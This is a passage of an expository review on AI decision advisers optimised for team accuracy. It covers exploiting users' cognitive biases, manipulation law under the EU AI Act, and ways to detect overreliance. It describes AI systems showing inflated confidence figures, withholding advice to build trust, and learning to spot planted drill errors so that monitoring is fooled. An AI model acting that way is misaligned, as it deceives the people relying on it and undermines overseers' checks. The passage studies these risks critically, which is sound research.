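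Most of these experiments lasted between one session and a few weeks and tested people on material they were still learning, so they are better evidence about whether beginners acquire a skill than about whether experts lose one. A chatbot that writes the whole answer also leaves people less to do than an adviser that recommends one of two diagnoses.

### Reliance without optimisation

The studies of skill loss show what can happen when people rely on AI, but they didn't test systems that exploit users' biases. Nobody had used a model of how people respond to advice to tune the polyp detectors or chatbots for the accuracy of users' final decisions. A doctor who looks less carefully because a detector is usually right may simply be relying on a useful tool.

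Only a few studies have tested people's own judgment after they received tuned advice. Noti and Chen found at most a weak improvement in people's own estimates, and Buçinca and colleagues found small and inconsistent differences in learning between policies. Both studies used short sessions, so they offer little evidence about lasting effects.

Tuning for team accuracy could nevertheless make skill loss worse. With *h* at 0.7, *a* at 0.9 and *s* at 0.8, a system can add two points to team accuracy by teaching the person enough to raise their unaided accuracy by ten points. It can add the same two points by getting them to switch in another 10% of disagreements, and changing a display to do that is usually much easier than teaching someone to read scans.

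The incentive also grows as skill declines. If *h* falls to 0.6, the same increase in switching adds three points instead of two. Regularly retraining a system on recent decisions would therefore reward it more for pushing people towards the AI's answer after they had lost skill. If the extra switching also reduced practice, each round of retraining could strengthen the incentive in the next. No experiment has yet followed people through several rounds of such retraining while testing them without the AI.

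## When is steering a biased person legitimate help?

Steering a biased person is legitimate help when it serves a goal they already have and they would still accept it after learning the rule behind it. Steering that works only while the rule stays hidden is much harder to defend. The hard cases are those where a hidden rule would prevent mistakes that would harm patients or defendants.

### The case for steering

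Every way of showing advice influences the reader. A radiologist might see the AI's answer before studying the scan, afterwards or not at all, and each choice changes some diagnoses. Carroll and colleagues point out that almost any AI system that interacts with people will influence them, and that some systems would be useless if they didn't. A program that chooses the order of maths exercises is supposed to change what students believe. A designer who ignores these effects leaves them to chance.

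Supporters of *nudging* make a similar argument about choices in general. A nudge changes how options are presented so that behaviour shifts predictably, without removing any option or changing financial incentives. Carroll and colleagues give the example of organ donation forms, where making donation the default greatly increases registrations because opting out takes effort.

Nudges like this often steer people for their own good, which makes them paternalistic. An AI adviser usually steers one person for the good of another, so the case for steering is stronger. Radiologists may be entitled to make bad choices about their own savings, but that doesn't entitle them to misread someone else's scan. In the constructed example given earlier, a more persuasive display raised team accuracy from 80% to 86%, which is 60 fewer errors in every 1,000 decisions. Anyone who rejects that display has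 to explain why preserving the radiologist's usual way of reacting to a screen matters more than preventing those 60 errors.

The radiologist also wants to be right. If they misread stated probabilities, a figure adjusted to offset the misreading gives them a more accurate impression than the true figure would. On reflection, they would probably prefer the decision they reach with the adjusted figure.

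This reasoning can even support beneficial deception. Carroll and colleagues report broad agreement that deception involves intending someone to believe what the deceiver thinks is false. The person in the earlier example is 80% sure of an answer that has only a 30% chance of being right, and switches because an AI that is 70% confident displays 91%. They now have a false belief about the AI's confidence, but they have given up the false belief that could hurt a patient, the one about their own answer.

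### The case against steering

A display that depends on secrecy bypasses the person's judgment. The radiologist may weigh the 91% sensibly, given what they think it means, but the optimiser chose that figure to produce a particular answer. People also can't consent to hidden influence, as Carroll and colleagues note, and they may fail to resist influence they don't want.

The radiologist is still accountable for the diagnosis. If a patient asks what changed the radiologist's mind, the radiologist will say that the AI was 91% sure, but it wasn't. The people who tuned the display had a large part in the decision, but the patient will probably never hear of them.

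Steering can also remove the independent check that the hospital wanted from a human reader. In the constructed example, the more persuasive display cut the share of wrong advice that people resisted from 50% to 20%. If the hospital believes the AI should decide some cases, it can let the AI decide them openly, so that everyone knows who made the decision. Steering gives the AI much of the same power, but the radiologist still signs the report.

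Someone also has to choose what the system steers people towards. Li and Yin used the same method to make people's decisions more accurate and, by changing only the target, to make them less fair. People's ratings of the explanations barely changed. Even a well-meaning designer may train the system on an answer key that contains mistakes. The system would then push hardest on a radiologist who had good reasons to disagree with the key.

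Opponents of steering can accept that no display is neutral. If an AI is 70% confident, showing 70% and showing an inflated 91% both influence the reader, but only 70% is its actual estimate. The comparison with ordinary nudges is also imperfect, because everyone who fills in a donation form sees the same default and can criticise it. An adaptive display may differ for each person and case, so two radiologists comparing their screens might not be able to work out the rule behind them. Carroll and colleagues call this practice *hypernudging* when it uses large amounts of data to nudge people continually.

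### Would the benefit survive disclosure?

If steering still works after people learn the rule behind it, there is little reason to hide the rule. The disclosure experiment by Li and colleagues, described earlier, gives only limited evidence on whether it does. People who learned that an AI was overconfident, and who had also practised with feedback, followed less of its advice, both wrong and correct, so the advice improved their accuracy about as much as before.

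Disclosure therefore seems to have weakened the steering without improving people's decisions overall. But Li and colleagues hadn't tuned the inflated confidence to help people, and calibrated confidence had produced a larger gain. So the result can't show how disclosure would affect a display that had been helping people.

In the stock-ranking experiment by Rahman and colleagues, people noticed that the AI was tailoring its arguments and were swayed anyway, though noticing the tailoring falls short of full disclosure.

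People don't necessarily endorse an effect that survives disclosure. Tversky and Kahneman's participants saw that a wheel of fortune had produced a number, yet their estimates still moved towards it. If anchoring on an AI's answer is equally hard to resist, a person might learn the adviser's rule, respond the same way, and resent the influence. The definition used so far wouldn't count this as exploiting a bias, because knowing the rule wouldn't change the response. We therefore also need to ask whether the person approves of the influence.

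Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how they want a system to influence them, and afterwards whether they approve of the change. They warn that a company's interests may conflict with the answers. Approval given afterwards is weaker evidence, since the system may have influenced that too.

### Consent, goals and who bears the errors

People can agree to a rule without knowing when it applies. Participants in a blinded drug trial agree not to know which treatment they are receiving. A radiologist could agree to a display that corrects for their known errors and keeps a record they can inspect later. Agreeing to "more accurate decisions" is much vaguer, and doesn't mean agreeing to see false confidence figures. If a hospital agrees on behalf of its staff, that is even weaker evidence that the radiologist consented.

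Knowledge of a person's bias can be used to help or harm them. Nizri and colleagues used prospect theory to correct for how people read probabilities. Wu, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2019), in *Reward-Based Deception with Cognitive Bias*, used it against a simulated adversary. They modelled opportunistic criminals who overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones, then calculated how to distribute police patrol hours so that the criminals would gain as little as possible while expecting more. In a small example of the bias, a person prefers an option worth 2.3 on average to one worth 2.5, a mistake that a defender would exploit and a helper would try to correct.

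An accurate adviser shares the radiologist's main goal, which makes it more like the helper. But radiologists may also want to keep their skills and be able to explain their decisions, and a team-accuracy score doesn't directly count either.

The radiologist can't consent on behalf of the patients. In the constructed example, the more persuasive display changes 81 people's answers from wrong to correct and 21 people's from correct to wrong, a net gain of 60. Medicine often accepts such trade-offs, but they are harder to accept when the errors fall on a different group from the one that benefits. In Noti and Chen's experiment, selective advice wrongly labelled fewer defendants as high risk than constant advice did, but missed more of those who went on to break their release terms. Defendants and possible victims could reasonably disagree about which policy was better, and comparing average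 scores wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

### Inflated confidence, deliberate anchoring and withheld advice

Inflated confidence does badly on these tests. People may stop responding to the confidence figure once they know how the system produced it, and wanting to be accurate in general doesn't mean consenting to be misled. Vodrahalli and colleagues presented their own display to show why designers should model human behaviour, not as something to deploy.

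A designer usually has a more honest option. The system could tell the person that when they disagree with the AI on cases like this one, they are right only 30% of the time. That fact justified the inflated figure, and the person can question it. If they still refuse to switch, a hospital can ask for a second reader or openly give the case to the AI. A corrected scale like the one Nizri and colleagues tested is also easier to defend if users know that the system adjusts the figures to match how people read them.

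Deliberate anchoring can be legitimate if the designer discloses it. Ma and colleagues showed the AI's answer first when they estimated that the AI was more likely than the person to be right. Nothing on that screen is false, and a person who knew the rule could use the order as information about who was probably right. The case for undisclosed anchoring is weak, because openly telling people who was more likely to be right worked almost as well.

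Withholding advice is acceptable when the advice is likely to mislead. But the person could mistake the AI's silence for agreement with an answer that is probably wrong. A short notice that silence doesn't mean agreement would prevent this, although the person would still lack the advice.

Withholding advice to build trust is the hardest of these policies to justify. In the earlier two-decision example, a far-sighted system stays silent on the first case so that the person will accept its advice on the second. If the cases are two patients, the first gets a worse decision so that the second can get a better one. The doctor doesn't know about this trade, and neither patient agreed to it.

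### What counts as manipulation?

Published definitions of manipulation disagree about these policies because they require different things. Carroll and colleagues compare definitions on four criteria: whether the system has an *incentive* to influence people, whether it has *intent*, whether the influence is *covert*, and whether it does *harm*. They discuss a definition by Susser and colleagues, who describe manipulation as intentional, covert influence that exploits weaknesses in someone's decision-making, and one by Kenton and colleagues, who wrote about language models. The table compares these two definitions with the EU AI Act's ban on manipulation.

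| Definition | Must it be intentional? | Must it be hidden? | Must it do harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susser and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kenton and colleagues | Leaves intent out | No, but hidden messages are one example | Yes, in a broad sense that includes false beliefs |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | No | No | Yes, significant harm |

The concept of intent is hard to apply to an optimiser. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They also describe a stricter test by Ashton, under which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it.

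An optimiser with a fitted response model comes close to meeting that test, because it predicts how each display will change the person's answer and picks the one that scores best. A contextual bandit may have learned only that red type earns more reward. It predicts that reward but not the person's reasoning or behaviour, so it arguably lacks foresight. The radiologist sees the same red type either way, so intent is a poor guide to how much protection they need.

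*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that a designer's intention can be attributed to the system, though this is complicated when the system acts autonomously. It also raises a possible alternative, which is to ask whether the harm was foreseeable, as courts do in negligence cases. That test suits tuned advisers better, since a designer can foresee that a team-accuracy reward might favour misleading displays even if they don't intend any particular one.

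Whether manipulation has to be covert is also disputed. Carroll and colleagues argue that it probably does, because someone who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, object that a guilt trip can be manipulative even when its target sees what is happening. The objection is a good one, because coercion, as Carroll and colleagues describe it, leaves someone with only one acceptable option. A guilt trip doesn't do that, and neither does an AI answer that still biases a radiologist who knows it is an anchor.

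Whether steering counts as harm depends on what it is compared with. One definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss counts an action as harmful if the person would have been better off, on balance, without it. In the first experiment by Li and colleagues, people with the overconfident AI improved on their unaided answers, but by less than people with the calibrated AI. The inflated confidence therefore looks helpful compared with no AI, but harmful compared with calibrated confidence. The comparison with calibrated confidence is more useful for a designer who could have shown either.

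### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 5(1)(a) of the Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. The technique must also cause significant harm to them or someone else, or be reasonably likely to. Recital 29, part of the Act's preamble, describes such harms as important adverse effects on physical or psychological health or on financial interests.

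The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques can cover techniques that nobody intended. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (February 2025) describes manipulative techniques as typically exploiting cognitive biases or other vulnerabilities, and gives the example of a system that learns them because they earn reward in training. The guidelines exclude merely incidental manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions. People's awareness of the influence doesn't make it lawful if they can't resist it, so the ban could cover anchoring that people notice but can't resist, as well as anchoring they don't notice.

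An inflated confidence figure could meet most of these conditions. It presents misleading information and is meant to produce a decision that the person wouldn't otherwise make. The Commission also says that people can make an informed decision only if they know how the system might affect their behaviour, which users of a secretly tuned display don't know.

The main obstacle to applying the ban is its requirement of significant harm. A display that improves diagnoses on average still causes some patients to be misdiagnosed who otherwise wouldn't have been. A lawyer could argue that harm to those patients is enough, since the ban covers harm to people other than the one deceived. But the Commission wants the prohibitions interpreted narrowly, and a provider would answer that patients as a group were better off. About a year after the guidelines came out, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red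 Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced an enforcement action under Article 5, so there was no decided case to follow. Companies that violate the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

Recital 29 also protects lawful medical treatment, such as psychological treatment or physical rehabilitation to which the patient has explicitly consented. This protection doesn't obviously cover a provider whose display misleads the doctor, because a patient who consents to treatment hasn't consented to having the doctor misled.

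The European Commission's *Article 14* covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes credit scoring and many safety-related products. Providers must supply these systems in a way that enables overseers to understand their limitations, interpret their output correctly and override it. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". An inflated confidence figure fits badly with them, because a person who takes it for the AI's estimate can't interpret it correctly. An unexplained blank screen raises the same problem when it looks like agreement.

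*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes Article 14 as an attempt to de-bias human oversight. Making people aware of the bias may not achieve that. In Vicente and Matute's experiment, the students who best estimated how often the AI was wrong also followed its wrong advice most often. A provider might warn users about automation bias and still sell a display that benefits from it. Article 14 also mentions only overreliance, although designers who inflate the AI's displayed confidence usually say they are correcting people's tendency to undervalue advice.

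The two articles apply from different dates. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, kept the original date of 2 February 2025 for the ban on manipulation. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, if the product needs an outside safety assessment.

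Article 14 will generally apply to high-risk systems already on the market by those dates only if their design later changes significantly. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private clinic could therefore keep using an older AI adviser without meeting the oversight rules. If the supplier retrained only the part that chooses the displays, a regulator would have to decide whether that was a significant design change.

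## How can exploitation be detected and limited?

Researchers can detect exploitation by changing the AI's accuracy, or what people know about its display, and measuring how people's decisions change. Team accuracy alone can't reveal exploitation, because a display can score equally well by persuading people or by informing them. Several safeguards make exploitation harder, but an optimiser can get around each of them, and few have been tested much.

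### What to measure besides team accuracy

Researchers can measure how well people catch an AI's mistakes by checking their accuracy on the cases it gets wrong. Some of those cases are hard even without advice, so researchers also need a comparison group that answers them without it. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, tutors who saw only the AI's answer were wrong on 66% of the questions the AI got wrong, and online participants were wrong on 76%. People without AI suggestions made significantly fewer errors on the same questions, so the advice caused some of the mistakes but not all.

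Researchers should also report the switch rate separately for cases where the person was right at first and cases where the AI was right. This requires recording each person's answer before they see the AI's, and counting only the cases where the two disagree. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* points out that when both start with the same answer, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI. Both rates matter, because people who ignored all advice would have a perfect record of resisting bad advice.

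Testing people's unaided accuracy before and after a period of AI use can reveal lost skill, if a comparison group works without the AI over the same period. Researchers can also give people a less accurate AI, on past cases with known answers, and see whether they follow it less. Finally, researchers can explain the display rule to some people and not to others. This last test comes closest to the definition of exploitation used here, because it measures how much of the gain depends on people not knowing the rule.

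Incident reports can't replace these tests. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* used language models to search 1,339 reported AI incidents for overreliance and found that the yearly number of cases had grown as AI spread. But these reports record only visible failures, so they could miss a display that exploits people while reducing the number of failures.

### Too much reliance or misplaced reliance

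People can lose accuracy by switching too often or too rarely, or by switching on the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these losses. They compare real people with a rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and chooses whichever answer is more likely to be right. The comparison uses four scores:

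- *R₀* is the accuracy of the person alone or the AI alone, whichever is higher.
- *R* is the accuracy of the rational decision-maker.
- *B* is the actual team accuracy.
- *Rₘ* is the accuracy of a rational decision-maker who has to switch as often as the real people did, but picks the best cases to switch on.

The two losses are then

reliance loss = (*R* − *Rₘ*)/(*R* − *R₀*)

discrimination loss = (*Rₘ* − *B*)/(*R* − *R₀*).

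Dividing by *R* − *R₀*, the most that choosing between the two answers could add, makes different experiments comparable.

Guo and colleagues say that people overrely if they switch to the AI's answer more often than a rational decision-maker would. By that standard, someone who follows an AI that was 95% likely to be right hasn't overrelied, even if the AI turns out to be wrong.

Suppose again that radiologists are right 70% of the time and the AI 90%, with two possible answers and independent errors. Suppose also that when they disagree, an ideal reader could always tell from the scan which was right. Then *R₀* is 90% and *R* is 97%. The table shows made-up results for the two displays from the earlier example, the verdict in large red type and the box around the fracture line. The losses are in percentage points and have not been divided by *R* − *R₀*.

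| | Red verdict | Boxed fracture |
|---|---|---|
| Team accuracy | 86% | 86% |
| Switched when only the AI was right | 80% | 62% |
| Switched when only the person was right | 80% | 10% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 14% | 63% |
| Reliance loss | 0.2 points | 9.6 points |
| Discrimination loss | 10.8 points | 1.4 points |
| Team accuracy if the AI's accuracy falls to 60% | 62% | 78% |

With the red verdict, people switch about as often as they should, but they can't tell when to. With the boxed fracture, they rarely switch by mistake but reject too much good advice. The last row shows what would happen if people kept switching at the same rates after the AI got worse.

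These measures detect a display that pushes people towards the AI in every case. But a display that steered people case by case would also lower the discrimination loss, even if they couldn't tell for themselves when the AI was right. To find out whether they can, researchers have to show them the same cases with a plain display or explain the steering rule to them.

Guo and colleagues applied their method to data from earlier experiments. In one by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission test questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the AI's explanations had failed to help because they led people to overrely on it. People did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so lowering their general trust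 in the AI would barely have helped. In an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained little from their answers, so people and the AI together had almost no chance of outperforming the AI alone.

The ideal score *R* is hard to estimate when every case is different. Guo and colleagues' main estimate treats the outcome of each recorded case as if a rational person could have known it, which makes *R* too high. They confirmed their conclusions with a more cautious estimate that groups similar cases. The method also assumes that people choose one of the two answers, so it doesn't suit tasks where they can settle on a number in between.

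### A bias or a reasonable belief?

Someone who keeps accepting an AI's answers may be failing to check them, or may have good reason to think the AI is accurate. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some biases, no number of recorded choices can show which explanation is correct.

In their model, a person repeatedly chooses between options that succeed or fail with unknown probabilities, and learns from the results. An observer sees only the choices. A person with a *static* bias misreads results at a fixed rate. If an option succeeds with probability *μ*, and the person reads a success as a success with probability *u* and a failure as a success with probability *v*, the success rate they perceive is

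*uμ* + *v*(1 − *μ*).

If an option works half the time, and a person recognises every success but also mistakes 40% of failures for successes, they see a success rate of 70%. An unbiased person whose option really works 70% of the time has the same experiences and makes the same choices, so an observer who sees only the choices can't tell the two people apart. In simulations with up to 800 choices per person, the best classifiers were right 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. An observer who also saw the true results could distinguish them. A hospital that learns its biopsy results is therefore better placed to detect the bias than a company that records only clicks.

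Intervening can help detect *confirmation bias*, in which people discount evidence against what they already believe. In this part of the model, the surer someone is that an option is good, the more likely they are to mistake its failures for successes. When the observer makes the option fail several times in a row, an unbiased person gives up on it, while a biased one keeps choosing it. When the observer could also dictate choices during the test, it separated the two types almost completely in 16 rounds. When it could only make an option fail after the person had freely chosen it, it needed 27 rounds but imposed 40% fewer failures on unbiased people.

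The same intervention can fail to reveal a static bias. If a person sometimes misses successes but always recognises failures (*v* = 0), they see forced failures as an unbiased person would. Biechy and colleagues leave open which interventions would work for other static biases, and whether choices alone could reveal confirmation bias. They did not test people. They consider even 16 forced failures far too disruptive for real use, and say that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited.

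A human response model has the same limitation, since it predicts whether a radiologist will switch but not why. An auditor inspecting it might find that high confidence figures persuade some doctors without learning whether those doctors are biased or well informed. A test that explains the display rule to some doctors avoids part of this problem, because it doesn't require diagnosing a bias.

### Rewarding unaided performance

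Attempts to make people rely on AI more appropriately have had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and found that interventions helped in seven, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. Another approach is to change the reward used to train the adviser, which acts on the system instead of the person.

A designer can reward an adviser partly for what people get right without it, as Buçinca and colleagues did with their mixed reward. In the earlier example, getting radiologists to switch in another 10% of disagreements added as much to team accuracy as raising their unaided accuracy by ten points through teaching. If the score is the average of team accuracy and unaided accuracy, the extra switching adds one point and the teaching adds six. If the extra switching also lowered unaided accuracy by two points, the mixed score would fall slightly.

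The evidence is weak so far, since Buçinca and colleagues found small and inconsistent gains in learning. Testing people without the AI on live cases also leads to more errors. If radiologists are right 70% of the time alone and 86% with the AI, they make about 16 more errors per 100 scans when they read alone. A hospital could instead test them on old scans with known diagnoses, although they may look more carefully during a test than in routine work.

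An optimiser could still inflate the AI's confidence on advised cases, because the mixed reward penalises this only if it makes people do worse on the test. It could also teach people only the kinds of scans in the test.

### Allowing only truthful displays

Designers can limit exploitation by restricting what the system may show. They might require every confidence figure to match the AI's calibrated estimate and every explanation to describe how the AI reached its answer. This would rule out Vodrahalli and colleagues' rescaled confidence and Li and Yin's altered scores. Designers would give up any team accuracy that a misleading display would have added.

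The evidence for this limit is indirect. In the first experiment by Li and colleagues, calibrated confidence helped people more than inflated confidence did, but this result doesn't show how much accuracy a designer would lose by banning confidence figures inflated by an amount tuned to help people.

True statements can also steer people. An optimiser could choose which facts to show, as the system that selected GPT-4's comments did, or when to stay silent. It could even change a calibrated figure by choosing which cases to group together. Suppose an AI and a radiologist disagree equally often on two kinds of scan, and the AI is right in 60% of the disagreements on one kind and 90% on the other. The radiologist switches to the AI's answer only when the reported figure is at least 75%. Reporting the combined figure of 75% would therefore make the radiologist switch on both kinds, while reporting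 separate figures would make the radiologist switch only on the second.

| Figure shown | Radiologist switches on | Accuracy in disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| 60% or 90%, depending on the scan | Second kind only | 65% |
| 75% on every scan | Both kinds | 75% |

Both displays are calibrated, but a system rewarded for team accuracy would choose the one that gives the radiologist less information. This choice makes the radiologist's own judgment less useful, but it might not count as exploitation, since a radiologist who knew about the grouping could still decide to switch at 75%.

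A stricter rule would fix the groups in advance and require the system to show the same facts for every case of the same kind. That would close these loopholes but also prevent honest personalisation, such as Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's method of calibrating the AI to each level of the doctor's confidence.

### Asking for a judgment first

Designers can limit anchoring by requiring people to answer before they see the advice. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on independent checks in software development, cites work by Buçinca and colleagues in which such designs reduced overreliance.

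Guo and colleagues' reanalysis suggests that judging a case before seeing the AI's estimate has limited benefit. In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, participants estimated the risk that defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's estimate with the case, and others saw it after making their own. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that people who judged first had lower reliance loss, meaning that they followed the AI closer to the ideal number of times. But their discrimination loss was slightly higher, meaning that they were no better at choosing when to follow it.

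Answering before seeing the AI's advice takes time, and people may enter a careless guess to get to it. Their first answers may also become less independent as they see more of the AI's output. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, a study of 46 people diagnosing colds, influenza and dengue fever, tracked how first answers changed over the session, in case people had begun to answer like the AI before seeing its advice on a case.

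An optimiser can also use a person's first answer to estimate how much persuasion they need. A system with a response model like Vodrahalli and colleagues' could show a higher confidence figure to someone who had firmly disagreed. Designers could prevent this by recording the first answer for auditors but keeping it from the part of the system that chooses the display.

### Drills with planted errors

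Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose testing people by secretly inserting mistakes into an AI's advice. They compare these *reliance drills* to the fake scam emails companies send their own staff. In their main example, an AI drafts doctors' replies to patients, and about one draft in a thousand contains a small but important medical error. The software blocks any reply sent during the drill. A doctor who tries to send the faulty draft learns of the mistake at once, and repeated failures could lead to a training course.

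Because the organisation knows where the error is in a drill, it can measure how often people catch errors, which it can't do from ordinary records. But if one draft in a thousand is a drill, a doctor who sends 50 replies a day faces only about a dozen drills a year. A doctor who catches nine out of twelve might have a true catch rate anywhere from 43% to 95%. At this rate, the organisation can use drills to compare hospitals or displays, but it learns little about any one doctor.

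Hunter and colleagues outline a trial with about 150 medical students but report no results. Some students would work alone, some with AI, and some with AI plus one or two drills. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites research by Parasuraman and Manzey as indirect support. In that research, experts became less vigilant when automation was consistently right and regained their vigilance when its reliability varied.

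Drills may make staff anxious, prompt them to reject good advice or drive them to AI tools that nobody monitors. An error that staff miss during a drill could hurt a patient. Hunter and colleagues would let doctors suspend drills in emergencies and would never run them in live nuclear command systems.

Drills could also lead hospitals to blame doctors unfairly. If an optimiser has selected a display because it makes doctors accept advice, a failed drill may be due more to the display than to the doctor. A hospital could check by randomly assigning displays and comparing how often doctors catch the planted errors with each.

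An AI adviser could weaken the test by learning to recognise planted errors and showing low confidence only on those cases. This would help doctors pass the drills while the adviser continued to inflate its confidence elsewhere. The people running the drills therefore need to plant realistic errors and keep the results out of the adviser's reward.

### Paying people to check

People may accept an AI's answer because checking isn't worth their time. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, extend Bansal and colleagues' calculation to include a bonus for solving a problem correctly without accepting the advice. Let a correct decision earn 1 and a wrong one cost *β*. If *h* is the person's accuracy alone, *λ* the effort of solving and *b* the bonus, a rational person accepts the AI's answer when its confidence is at least

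*h* + (*bh* − *λ*)/(1 + *β*).

With *h* = 0.7, *λ* = 0.2, *β* = 1 and no bonus, the threshold is 60%, so the person will accept an answer that is 60% likely to be right even though they would be right 70% of the time alone. A bonus of *λ*/*h*, or about 0.29, raises the threshold to 70% and removes this incentive to overrely.

Holstein and colleagues tested the idea with 180 people, 60 in each of three groups. Participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each one, they saw the AI's answer and confidence level, then either accepted the answer or classified the photograph themselves. One group earned 6p for every correct answer. Another earned 3p, plus 3p if they had classified the photograph themselves. The third earned 3p, plus 6p if they had classified the photograph themselves and the AI's confidence was low.

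| | No bonus | Bonus on every photograph | Bonus when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without solving | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Team accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer outright, but their effect on accuracy is much less certain. Holstein and colleagues report that the targeted bonus significantly improved team accuracy (*p* < 0.001), yet the difference is only 0.09 standard deviations, which would normally be undetectable with 60 people per group. The researchers weighted some participants more heavily than others, and their test may have treated the weighted data as a larger sample than it was. The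 7.4-point gain where people usually beat the AI is more promising, but it is uncertain for the same reason.

The bonus on every photograph mostly encouraged people to look independent. In almost half of cases, they chose to solve the problem themselves and then gave the AI's answer. Some may have worked it out and agreed, but others said they had done it for the money. The targeted bonus reduced this behaviour, but people found the work more demanding and completed fewer photographs. Where the AI was usually better than they were, they also accepted its answer only 52.3% of the time, compared with 73.4% without a bonus.

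An optimiser could exploit the targeted bonus because the AI's own confidence determined when people earned it. A system that inflated its confidence would make its answer more persuasive and remove the bonus for checking it. An employer could avoid this by offering the bonus on a random sample of cases, but would then also be paying people to check advice that was probably right.
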